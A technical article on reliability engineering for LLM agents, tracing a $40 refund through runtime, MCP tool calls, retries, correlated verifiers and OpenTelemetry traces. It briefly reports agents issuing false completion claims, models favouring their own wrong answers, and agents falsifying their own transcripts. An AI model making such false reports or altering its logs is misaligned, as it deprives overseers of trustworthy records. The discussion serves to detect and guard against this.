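# Reliability engineering for LLM agent systems: observability, error propagation and independent checks on completion claims

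## How an agent runtime works and where errors get lost

A large language model (LLM) turns text into more text. On its own it cannot send an email or move money. An LLM agent combines the model with software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the output specifies no further actions. Reliability engineering for agents is about how the people who run or depend on such a system find out that something has gone wrong. The field covers observability (what records a system leaves of its own operation), error propagation (whether and how a failure in one part reaches the others) and independent checks on completion claims. A completion claim is an agent's statement that it has done a task. A check on it is independent when its evidence comes from somewhere the agent cannot write to.

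The agent runtime is the software around the model. People who build coding agents usually call it the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the runtime selects which observations reach the model, assembles the context, executes the actions, keeps the state, and detects and recovers from failures. The model can therefore take account of a failure only if the runtime passes it on.

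An agent runtime is built around a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command". The runtime executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Barbaste and colleagues found variations on this loop in all eleven systems they examined, which ranged from about 100 lines of Python to around a million lines of Rust.

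### A refund, hop by hop

A customer pays a shop $90 for two lamps. One arrives broken, and she asks the shop's support agent for $40 back. The shop takes payments through Stripe, a payment processor, and has given the agent a refund tool.

The runtime begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model will get: the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the customer's new message. Models accept a limited amount of text at once, so the runtime has to cut long conversations. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Other runtimes keep a sliding window of recent text, and Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent System Operations* that such windows can drop early instructions that still matter. If the window drops the shop's rule that a manager must approve refunds above $30,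 the model call still goes ahead and no component raises an error, because nothing has failed in a way a program would detect. The shop learns of the lost rule only if somebody happens to read the assembled prompt in the trace, the linked record of the run's model calls and tool calls. The context can also contain text that doesn't belong there. If an earlier job saved an error page in place of a product note, the runtime inserts the error page as though it were the note.

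The context then goes to a provider, the service that runs the model. Many runtimes send it through a gateway, which chooses a provider and translates the request into that provider's format. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant runtime with eight providers behind such a gateway, with a self-hosted model as the first choice and commercial ones as fallbacks. When the preferred provider times out or rejects the request, the gateway tries the next one. As intended, the customer gets her answer without noticing the outage, but the shop may not notice it either. If the gateway logs the failure to a file nobody opens, the shop can stay on its third-choice model for weeks. If every provider fails, the runtime may report only the last error, which may be unlike the first.

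A provider can also return an incomplete response, because model calls have an output limit and a tool call that reaches it is cut off. Pi, a small open-source runtime in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, does not execute any tool call from a truncated message, since the recovered arguments can pass validation and still be incomplete. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a request for a partial refund includes an amount in cents, and a request without an amount refunds the whole payment. Without Pi's check, a refund request that lost its amount to truncation would give the customer the full $90. An agent that writes 40 instead of 4000 refunds forty cents, and that request is also valid. The runtime would detect no error in either case, leaving the shop's bookkeeper or the customer to discover the mistake.

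The tool call itself may travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects LLM applications to external tools and data. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, and the server that hosts the tool answers with content and a flag named isError. What happens to a failure depends on its type:

- A tool execution error is a failed API request, an invalid input or a breach of a business rule. It comes back as an ordinary result with isError set to true. The client, meaning the runtime's end of the connection, should pass it to the model so that the model can correct the request.
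- A protocol error is an unknown tool, a malformed request or a server error. It comes back as a separate kind of message, which the client may pass to the model but need not.

The Model Context Protocol's developer guide, *Errors*, is stricter than the specification and describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". The specification takes precedence, so whether the agent learns that the refund tool no longer exists depends on which client the shop installed. Neither protocol errors nor the isError flag helps if the tool's programmer caught the exception and returned empty text with isError set to false. The model then receives a result marked as successful, and any record of the exception is only in the tool server's log.

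### When the response and the effect disagree

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as a tuple, (a, r, S, S'). Here a is the action the agent dispatches and r is the response it gets back. S is the true state of the world before the action, and S' the true state after it. For the refund, a is the request for 4000 cents, r is whatever the tool returns, and S and S' are the books at Stripe and at the shop before and after. They call a tool atomic if and only if

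r ≡ (S → S')

that is, if the response faithfully encodes the change. An atomic tool either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. The definition separates two paths that programmers tend to treat as one. The response channel carries what the agent hears about the action. The effect channel is the path by which the action changes the world.

Ordinary infrastructure can make r wrong in several ways. Stripe may create the refund but its reply may get lost, so the runtime reports a timeout even though S' already contains the refund. If the agent tries again, the shop may pay twice, because Stripe allows several refunds against one charge as long as their total stays within the original amount, and two $40 refunds fit within $90. An idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver discard the second copy, would prevent this. If the agent looks up the refund right after creating it, the lookup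 may query a copy of the database that hasn't caught up yet and find nothing. A tool that is supposed to refund the money and mark the lamp as returned may do only one of these and report success for both. Mansoor and colleagues add a case in which another person or process changes the record after the agent has read it, so an action fails even though it was valid for the state the agent last saw.

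An accurate response can become outdated. A new refund may have the status "pending", and Stripe's *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending* (2025) describes a field, added in April 2025, that gives the reason: the refund is processing, the shop's balance is too low to cover it, or the original payment hasn't settled. A refund that waits too long for funds fails. For payment methods where Stripe must first ask the customer for bank details, "succeeded" means the money is expected to arrive, and the customer's bank can still send it back. A failed refund can take up to 30 days to return to the shop's balance. Stripe then sends a refund.failed event to the shop's software, possibly weeks after the agent's run ended, and the shop has to find another way to pay the customer. The shop receives this event only if its software is set up to listen for it, and a shop that follows only Stripe's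 minimum recommendation listens for refund.created instead.

A verdict on the refund therefore needs a test that does not go through r. Mansoor and colleagues use a postcondition, written C(S'): a yes-or-no function of the state after the action, equal to 1 only if every intended effect is there, in full and correct. For the lamp it could be:

C(S') = [a refund exists] ∧ [its payment is this order's payment] ∧ [its amount is 4000] ∧ [there is only one]

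The symbol ∧ means "and". A test with only the first clause would pass the forty-cent refund. The other clauses describe what the shop wants, which no one can derive from the tool's interface, so somebody has to write them for each task, and it is easy to get them wrong. One sample task in the same paper requires the agent to activate a customer record and send exactly one welcome message, but the paper's postcondition for that task tests only the customer's status and activation date, not the message.

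The shop must also decide whether "refunded" means that Stripe has accepted the request or that the customer has her money. If it means that she has her money, the test can't be settled yet when the agent finishes. Mansoor and colleagues allow for this kind of delay by adding a third verdict, "unknown", for a state that is still inconclusive.

### How the run ends

The runtime appends the tool's response to the context and calls the model again. This call can fail in all the ways the first could, and the model may also treat "pending" as "paid". If the model requests another tool, the loop repeats. If it writes a message instead, the run ends. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop shared by Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw as ending "when the model elects to deliver rather than act". This rule does not depend on whether the refund was paid. Bolin notes that in Codex, a closing message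 such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" signals the end of the turn, so the completion claim also stops the loop.

Some runtimes check the work before ending a run. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, blocks a final answer if the model has changed code files in that turn without producing fresh evidence that they work. Aider feeds lint errors and failing tests back to the model, by default up to three times. OpenHands has an optional mode in which a second model judges each finished run and either accepts it or sends the agent back to work. These checks suit code, which often has a test suite, but a refund desk would have to build its own. A run can also end because it has reached a set limit. Hermes allows 90 rounds by default, then calls the model once more for a summary. A customer who receives that summary may be unable to tell whether the job was finished.

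The runtime then delivers the message, and this step can also fail. If the chat service drops the message, the transcript still contains a confirmation, but the customer never receives it and writes in again.

### Four outcomes

Wang and colleagues point out that completing a task does not imply success at it. For example, a software build can run to the end and leave a broken program. Comparing the agent's claim with the postcondition gives four cases.

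| | Postcondition holds | Postcondition does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports the task done** | True success | False success |
| **Agent reports the task not done** | Unreported success | Honest failure |

In a false success, the agent tells the customer that her $40 is on its way when no refund exists. An honest failure wastes some of her time, but she knows she hasn't been refunded and can ask for a person. A lost reply tends to produce an unreported success, in which the refund goes through but the agent apologises, the customer asks again, and a second $40 leaves the account. "I have submitted your refund" can be true when "you have been refunded" is false, so anyone who counts false successes has to define the postcondition first.

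### Silent failure and gray failure

Whether an agent's claim is true is a separate question from whether anyone finds out about an error. Wu, working from postmortems of a runtime in daily use, defines a silent failure as one whose error signal never reaches a human in actionable form. An alert that reads "job failed" and gives no cause is not actionable. Silent failure and false success can occur together or separately. If the agent confirms a refund that Stripe has rejected, and the rejection also reaches a clerk who can reissue it, the claim is false but the failure is not silent. A nightly job that dies without a message has failed silently without claiming anything.

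*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) described an earlier version of this idea in cloud computing, drawing on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Its model includes a system, the applications that use it, an observer inside the system that monitors its health, and a reactor that makes repairs when the observer reports a fault. Gray failure occurs when at least one application detects that the system is unhealthy while the observer registers it as healthy. For example, the part of a server that handles requests may get stuck while the part that sends a regular "I am alive" signal keeps working. Clients get no service, but the observer still receives the signals, so the reactor never starts a repair. In one set of Azure incidents, virtual machines lost their network connection, but their manager kept receiving their signals through the host machine, by a route that did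 not use that connection. No repair began until a user complained. A clean crash is easier to handle because both the applications and the observer detect it. Huang and colleagues call the mismatch differential observability, and Li and Huang (2024), in a conference talk also titled *Gray Failure*, still described it as the key feature.

The lamp refund fits the model fairly well. The customer is the application, and the observer is the shop's monitoring, which probably counts finished runs and failed requests. The run finished and no request failed, so the dashboard is green even though the $40 is missing. The customer is less able to notice the failure than Azure's users, who could tell that they had no service. A refund normally takes 5 to 10 business days to show up, and meanwhile she has been told in a courteous message that everything is in order.

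A language model can also turn error text in its context into a fluent, plausible account in which no error appears. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and ranks it as worse than gray failure because it gives false information to the person who might have caught the fault, whereas gray failure only leaves them without a signal.

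## What theory says about acknowledgements, retries and independent checks

When a refund request times out, the shop's agent can't tell whether the request never reached Stripe, is still waiting in a queue, or got a reply that was lost. Engineers who build distributed systems (programs on separate machines that cooperate by sending messages) studied this problem for decades before LLM agents existed, and their main results apply to agents with little change. Probability theory helps work out how quickly small error rates add up over a long run and how much a second check adds to the first.

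### Silence after a request

The classic illustration is the two generals problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits it to a 1978 text by Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hilltops above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B cannot be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, so he waits for A to acknowledge it.

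No number of messages is enough for the two generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. Zero messages can't work either, because B would never hear of the plan.

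A refund is an easier problem because the shop and Stripe don't have to act at the same moment, and the shop knows that the refund exists once it receives one accurate reply. The difficulty returns when no reply comes. In Halpern and Moses' main definition, a processor knows a fact only if the fact holds in every situation that the processor can't distinguish from the present one. After a timeout, the agent's side has the same record whether the request or the reply went missing, so the agent doesn't know whether the refund exists. A more capable model wouldn't know either, because its input would be the same in both cases. A tool that reports the timeout as "outcome unknown" is accurate, whereas "refund failed" may be false.

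### Who can confirm that the work is done

Even when a reply arrives, it may come from a part of the system that cannot confirm the whole task succeeded. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return bad data, the software may make a copying mistake, the network may drop or alter a packet, and either machine may crash halfway. A network that guarantees perfect transmission removes only one of these threats. The program still has to read the copy back from the second disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and compare it with the original's. With that check in place, a more reliable network reduces retries but does not affect whether the final copy is correct. The paper's general claim, the end-to-end argument, is that a function like this can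 be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the endpoints.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at M.I.T. that verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, the computers that join local networks. Programmers assumed that this protected their data, but the data was unprotected while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

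Acknowledgements have the same weakness. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent the sender an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message, but Saltzer and colleagues report that this was never very helpful to applications. An application needs confirmation of whether its request was carried out, and only the application at the other end can provide that.

In the lamp refund, the provider returns a complete response, the tool returns isError set to false, and the run finishes. Each of these signs of success covers only one hop. The agent is closer to the M.I.T. gateway than to an endpoint, since it copies an amount from a conversation into a request and can alter it on the way. The endpoints are the shop's order record, which shows what the customer is owed, and Stripe's ledger, which shows what it has paid out. Comparing the two catches an error from any hop between them.

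Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, partly because identifying the ends takes care. In a live phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, so the network should deliver sound promptly even if it is damaged. Someone listening to a recorded message cannot do this. For a refund, the far end depends on what the shop means by "refunded". Intermediate checks are still useful. If a network drops one message in a hundred, the chance that a whole file arrives intact falls exponentially with its length, so a program that sends long files and checks them only at the end will spend most of its time starting again.

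### Retrying without paying twice

A sender that receives no reply can either give up, in which case the action may never happen, or repeat the request until it gets a reply. Engineers call the second policy at-least-once delivery, because the receiver may get several copies. Repeating a request is safe if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it many times has the same effect as doing it once. "Mark this lamp as returned" is idempotent. "Refund $40" is not, but it becomes idempotent if reworded as "Carry out refund 7731 for $40, unless you already have", where 7731 is the idempotency key.

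A network can discard duplicates that it made itself. But Saltzer and colleagues point out that when an application repeats a request, the network treats it as a new message, so only the application can recognise the duplicate. This is harder with an agent, because a model that retries writes a new tool call, possibly in different words, and the key still has to stay the same. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key as a hash (a short fingerprint) of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time rounded to an interval. If the model rewords a note attached to the refund, the contents change and so does the key. A retry in the next interval also gets a new key. And if the customer's second lamp is broken too, a legitimate second refund with identical contents in the same interval gets the same key as the first, so the receiver discards it.

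*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, avoids the rewording problem by computing the key from a few chosen fields. It answers a repeated key with the stored result of the first attempt. By default it looks for repeats within 24 hours, so a retry two days later would pay again. Somebody at the shop still has to choose fields that distinguish a repeated request from a new one, such as the order number and the individual lamp.

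The receiver must also accept idempotency keys, and many don't. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, used a set of tools in which only two of the eleven non-idempotent write operations take a key, and it suggests that the share is even lower in many real interfaces. It also warns about runtimes that retry automatically below the level of the model. When the reply to a non-idempotent write is lost, such a runtime repeats the write, but the model still receives one result for its one call.

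### Why a lookup can miss a refund that exists

Where there is no key, the agent can check the current state before it retries, as the wrapper built by Mansoor and colleagues does. But many large services are only eventually consistent. If writes stop, all copies of a record will in time return the last value written, but until then a read may return an old one. Suppose there are N copies, a write counts as complete once W of them have it, and a read queries R of them. If W + R > N, every read includes at least one copy with the completed write. With three copies, W = 2 and R = 2 satisfy this condition, but W = 1 and R = 1 do not, because the read may go to one of the two copies that might not have the write yet.

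Some databases guarantee that a client will always see its own writes, often only within a session. A checker that runs separately from the agent is a different client and may not have this guarantee, so a more independent check may have to wait longer. Finding a refund in the ledger shows that it was made, but finding nothing shows very little until the write has had time to appear.

Even with perfectly current data, the agent can cause a duplicate refund. Its first request may still be in a queue when it checks, correctly finds no refund and sends a second request, and then both arrive. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* states as a proposition that, without a limit on how long a request can stay in transit, verification alone cannot ensure that an action happens exactly once. If the shop knows such a limit, the agent can wait that long before checking. If the requests carry the same key,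 the receiver applies only one of them, whenever they arrive.

### How errors add up over a long run

If a run has N steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the run succeeds with probability p^N. When each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step run succeeds about 90% of the time and a 50-step run about 60%. The run's success rate drops below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

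*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the calculation around and asks how long a task can be at a given success rate s. Solving p^H = s for the length H gives

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, raising the per-step success rate p from 99% to 99.9% extends the run length H from 69 steps to 693, so a small improvement on each step allows a run ten times as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to working time. If the risk of failure per unit of time, called the hazard, is constant, then doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. The essay offers this as a baseline and calls the evidence for a constant hazard "merely suggestive".

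The assumption that steps fail independently is the weak one, and real results fall both above and below what it predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of dependent software requests, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did each one separately. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Some of that gap comes from the grading. The benchmark judges a chain by its final result and the earlier steps that matter to that result, so a run can pass despite intermediate mistakes that would have failed a segment on its own.

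*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found the opposite for Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. It should have completed 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in their errors. That can't be the full explanation, because a run that needs every step to be right fails at its first error, and later errors can't lower the score further. The later parts must have been more likely to fail even in runs that had passed so far, perhaps because the context was longer or because an earlier part left damage that a short task's test would not detect. The average over all ten models also rose slightly between long and very long tasks, from 50.5% to 52.1%, which no value of p can produce.

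Other evidence suggests that risk changes within a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. This average can mix steps that went wrong on their own with steps that followed an earlier mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and suggests that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course. The 60% figure is therefore best used as a warning about long runs, not as a forecast for any particular agent.

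Recovery may matter more than the error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run that picks up an error with probability q at each step. Once the run contains an error, at each step it recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. With the paper's values of 0.03 for q and 0.05 for b, and no recovery, every run that has picked up an error faces a 5% risk of failure at each further step. If r is 0.3, a rough calculation suggests that the run contains an error about a tenth of the time, and the average risk of failure falls to around half a percent per step. But r depends on the checks, because an agent can't correct an error that nobody has detected.

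### What a second check is worth

Suppose that one check misses a fraction m of the errors put to it, and that a second check misses the same fraction. If their misses are independent, m² of the errors get past both. If the misses have correlation ρ, the definition of correlation gives

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.2, the probability that both checks miss is 4% at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1, where the second check adds nothing. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

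More checks of the same kind may not help much. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each error its own chance of being missed, so some errors are easy to catch and others get past nearly every check. For example, one error in nine might get past every check, while each check misses a tenth of the rest. Each check then has a miss rate of m = 0.2, and the correlation between checks is ρ = 0.5. A third check lowers the joint miss rate from 12% to 11.2%, and further checks cannot bring it below 11.1%. Three independent checks with the same individual miss rate would have a joint miss rate of 0.8%.

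An agent that checks its own work is likely to have a high ρ. If the tool reported success but no refund exists, rereading the transcript will only turn up the same report of success. An LLM judge that reads only the transcript has the same problem, even if it is a different model. Checking Stripe's ledger avoids relying on the transcript, but the check can still repeat the agent's misunderstanding. An agent that entered 40 because it wrongly believed the field takes dollars will look for a refund of 40, find it, and confirm the refund as correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming, where an agent misreads a specification and then writes code and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. A second agent helps only if it doesn't inherit the misreading, for instance from the first agent's code or explanations. For the refund, somebody has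 to write the postcondition from the shop's policy, not from the agent's account of it.

The model itself is another source of correlation. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh context and without telling them which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, with the odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. For a model that accepts 20% of other models' errors, those ratios would mean accepting roughly 37% to 68% of its own. The size of the effect may not carry over from medical images to refunds, but the design rules out the explanation that the models recognised a label.

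Using different models should lower ρ, though probably not to zero. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for validation by several models, notes that models from different families may still share training sources and biases, and concludes that a simple majority vote is insufficient when their failures are correlated. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured the effect of using different formal languages when models turn programming problems into specifications. It compared pairs of specifications written in one language with pairs written in two. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way less often with two languages. The rate fell modestly on one set of problems, from 25.23% to 21.88%, and more sharply on another, from 10.07% to 5.72%.

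The values of m and ρ used above are illustrations, and theory can't supply the real ones. If a tenth of the shop's runs fail, two checks with m = 0.2 let through 0.4% of all runs at ρ = 0 and 1.2% at ρ = 0.5, and the shop can't tell which figure applies until it measures. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* calls for testing checkers on the agent's own mistakes, because a checker can do very well on made-up mistakes and still miss the ones this agent tends to make. The shop also has to measure how often replies get lost, how far lookups lag behind writes and how often an agent reports success it hasn't achieved.

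## What traces, logs and receipts record

All of these measurements depend on records. A shop may have several records of the same refund: the agent's message to the customer, the trace from the agent's runtime, the log of the server that hosts the refund tool, and the entry in Stripe's ledger. These records differ in what they contain and in who could have changed them.

### How a run becomes a trace

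A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call, and has a name, a start time, an end time, a status and a set of named values called attributes. It also has its own identifier, an identifier shared by every span in the trace, and the identifier of its parent, the span for the operation that started it. The first span has no parent. A trace viewer can use these fields to rebuild the run as a tree and draw it as nested bars on a timeline.

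When the customer's message about the lamp arrives, the runtime opens a span for the whole run. Each model call and tool call opens a child span, which closes when the response comes back. Instrumentation, the code that creates these spans, wraps the functions it observes. An operation without instrumentation leaves no span, and the trace doesn't show that one is missing.

Instrumentation can pass the current identifiers between functions inside one program, but they have to travel with the request when it goes to another program. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines the traceparent header for this. The header contains a version number, the trace identifier (32 hexadecimal digits), the calling span's identifier (16 digits) and a flag for whether the caller is keeping the trace. A tool server that reads the header can record its own spans as children of the runtime's span. Wang (2026),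 in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from a company that sells an AI gateway, notes that there are now conventions for passing this context over MCP, but that not every MCP implementation follows them. If a tool server ignores the header, it starts its own trace, and the shop ends up with two traces for one refund, each of which looks complete.

Traces also tend to cover only one organisation's systems. The shop can send a traceparent header to its model provider or to Stripe, but it doesn't get their internal spans back, so it has only one span per request, timed from its own side. To follow a request further, somebody has to match other identifiers, such as the provider's response ID or Stripe's refund ID. These identifiers matter most when an outcome arrives after the run has ended. A refund.failed event that arrives two weeks later has no link to the original trace, so the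 shop's software will record it in a new one. Unless both traces contain the refund ID, nobody can connect the failure to the conversation in which the agent promised the refund.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces, metrics and logs. Its semantic conventions standardize the names of spans and attributes, so a dashboard can read data from software it wasn't built specifically for. The main documents for generative AI are *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. An agent run mostly uses three kinds of span.

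| Span | Covers | Main attributes | Attributes a user must switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent | One run of an agent | Agent name and version, conversation ID, requested model | Instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions |
| chat | One model call | Provider, requested and actual model, reason the model stopped, token counts | Instructions, messages in and out |
| execute_tool | One tool call | Tool name, call ID, tool type | Arguments, result |

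Some of these attributes would reveal failures from the lamp example. A finish reason of "length" means the model stopped at its output limit, which would identify a truncated refund request. If the requested and actual models differ, the gateway may have fallen back to another provider. The provider's name is less reliable for detecting this, because the instrumentation fills it in from the information available to it, and OpenTelemetry warns that the name "may differ from the actual model provider".

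The conventions require the attribute error.type whenever an operation ends in an error. Its value is a short category such as "timeout" or "500", with "_OTHER" as the fallback. These categories are easy to count, but nobody can learn from "500" which rule the refund broke or whether a retry is safe. The attribute also stays empty if the error goes unnoticed, for example when a tool catches an exception and returns a normal result.

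The conventions are usable but unfinished. OpenTelemetry marks error.type as stable but nearly all the AI-specific attributes as "Development", so they can still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in each of the five releases from v1.37 to v1.41. In v1.37, gen_ai.provider.name replaced gen_ai.system. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, instrumentation written for v1.36 or earlier should keep its old names unless the user chooses otherwise, so two components in one system can use different names for the same attribute. A dashboard that searches only for the new name will omit model calls recorded under the old one, without warning. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository, which according to Wang had no official release as of August 21. A team that adopts the conventions should at least record which version each component emits.

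The conventions also include an event for recording evaluation results, which can hold a score and an explanation. OpenTelemetry doesn't produce the score itself. If the shop has written a postcondition, it could use this event to attach the result to the run.

### A green trace with no refund

Suppose that Stripe rejects the $40 refund. The tool's programmer has caught the exception and returned empty text marked as a success, and the tool server has no instrumentation. With default settings, the trace could look like this:

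| Span | Parent | Seconds | Status | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent support | none | 0.0–6.4 | no error | Conversation ID |
| chat | invoke_agent | 0.1–2.5 | no error | Model stopped to call a tool |
| execute_tool create_refund | invoke_agent | 2.5–3.2 | no error | Tool name, call ID |
| chat | invoke_agent | 3.2–6.3 | no error | Model stopped normally |

In the last span, the model wrote that the customer's $40 was on its way. Every row in the trace is accurate, but the trace omits the rejection because it happened between the tool server and Stripe, where no code was creating spans. An OpenTelemetry span's status starts as "unset" and becomes "error" only if some code changes it, so a green bar means that no code reported a problem.

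The gen_ai.tool.call.result attribute, which users have to switch on, would have exposed this failure because it would have been empty where a refund ID belonged. If the shop doesn't want to store whole results, its refund tool can write only the refund ID to a separate attribute. An alert on every create_refund span without an ID would then catch the failure, and the shop would store only one short string per refund. Instrumenting the tool server would also have helped, because the rejected request to Stripe would have had its own span with an error status.

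Neither measure covers every missing refund. If a pending refund fails after the run has ended, none of the run's attributes can record the failure. The forty-cent refund would appear in gen_ai.tool.call.arguments, but a reader would recognize the error only if they knew that 40 should have been 4000.

Wang and colleagues argue that this limits ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for abnormal patterns in logs. The trace above contains no such patterns. Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, makes a similar complaint about two families of monitoring product. One can record that a request returned status code 200 and the other that a model produced 256 tokens, but neither can show whether the agent is still reliable. Liu is describing and promoting his own company's framework, but the refund trace supports this part of his complaint.

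### Cost, sampling and privacy

The result attribute is off by default for reasons that a shop can't ignore. OpenTelemetry tells instrumentation not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive, and because the people who watch a service's health may have no business reading its customers' messages. It describes three patterns of use:

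- record no content, which is the default;
- record content on the spans, which suits testing or small volumes where the storage meets privacy rules;
- store content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and put only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production when volume or sensitivity is a concern.

Trace volume grows quickly because the runtime resends the conversation at every round. If each round adds c tokens of text and every model span records its full input, a run of n rounds stores about c × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. A 90-round run stores roughly 45 times the text of the conversation itself. Storing each message once and referring to it avoids this duplication but makes the log more complicated.

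Another way to save money is to keep only some traces. Head sampling selects them when a run starts, and the traceparent flag passes the decision to other components. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, ten of them go wrong, and it keeps 1% of traces, it can expect to have a trace of one failed refund every ten months. Head sampling can't favour refunds either, because the model hasn't picked a tool when the run starts.

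With tail sampling, the system selects which traces to keep after a run ends, typically those that contain an error or took unusually long. This works well for crashes, but a false success looks like a normal run, so these rules discard most false-success traces. A shop whose agent issues refunds needs a rule based on what was at stake, such as keeping every run that called create_refund, whatever its status.

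Privacy is a reason not to keep the conversation for long, because the text that would settle a dispute also contains the customer's name, address and perhaps her bank details. The shop can store the refund ID, order number and amount for as long as it needs them for its accounts, and delete the conversation much sooner. It could still check whether the refund was right, but it could not find out why the agent made a mistake.

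### Records ranked by independence

Records are more independent when they are harder for the agent to influence. The table lists them from least to most independent. "Receiver" means the system the action was supposed to change.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | The model | The model, or anyone who can put text in its context | That the agent made the claim |
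| Runtime's log or trace | The runtime | The shop's engineers, and the agent if it can write to the same storage | Which calls the runtime made and what came back |
| Tool server's log | The tool server | Its operator, and the agent if it has access to that machine | That the call arrived, and whatever else the programmer chose to log |
| Receiver's current state | The receiver | The receiver, and anyone it permits to make changes | That the refund exists now, with this amount and status |
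| Receipt signed by the receiver | The receiver | Nobody without the signing key, unless the change is detectable | That the receiver issued this statement |

The runtime's log is much more reliable than the summary, because ordinary code writes it without assessing whether the job went well. A support agent whose only tools are a lookup and a refund also cannot alter the log. But a coding agent can often run any command on the machine, so it can change any file that its user account can change, which may include its own log. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in an August 2026 investigation that agents had falsified their own transcripts. The usual protection is to send each span to another machine as soon as it closes, using credentials that can add records but cannot edit or delete them.

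Even an unaltered log records only the response channel. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare count of how far the two channels can diverge. The paper uses "receipt" for any tool response, signed or not. On AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents fill in grids such as a weekly meal plan, agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 episodes done. In 393 of those 1,074 episodes (37%), the grid held a wrong value that the agent's receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts were true, since the tool had stored what the agent sent. On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, all 72 writes that reported success had changed the database. The 37% comes from puzzles chosen for difficulty, and Pakhomov and colleagues say that their designs don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

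The runtime's log is also weakened as evidence because it serves as the model's memory, and runtimes edit it to save space or tidy up after errors. Pakhomov and colleagues tested the effects of such edits by freezing agents that had stored a wrong value, changing the history, and letting another model continue. With a truthful note about the error, the model got 66% of the remaining items right, compared with 51% with a neutral note. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have stored the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, although the truthful note and the rewritten history both contained the right answer. This is a reason for the shop to keep the original log separate from the version that the runtime shortens for the model.

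A database record can also simply repeat the agent's claim. Stripe's ledger is independent evidence of a refund because Stripe adds the entry only when it processes the refund. But if the shop's own order system has a "refunded" field that the agent sets through a tool, that field records only the agent's claim that it issued the refund, and a checker that reads it has no independent evidence.

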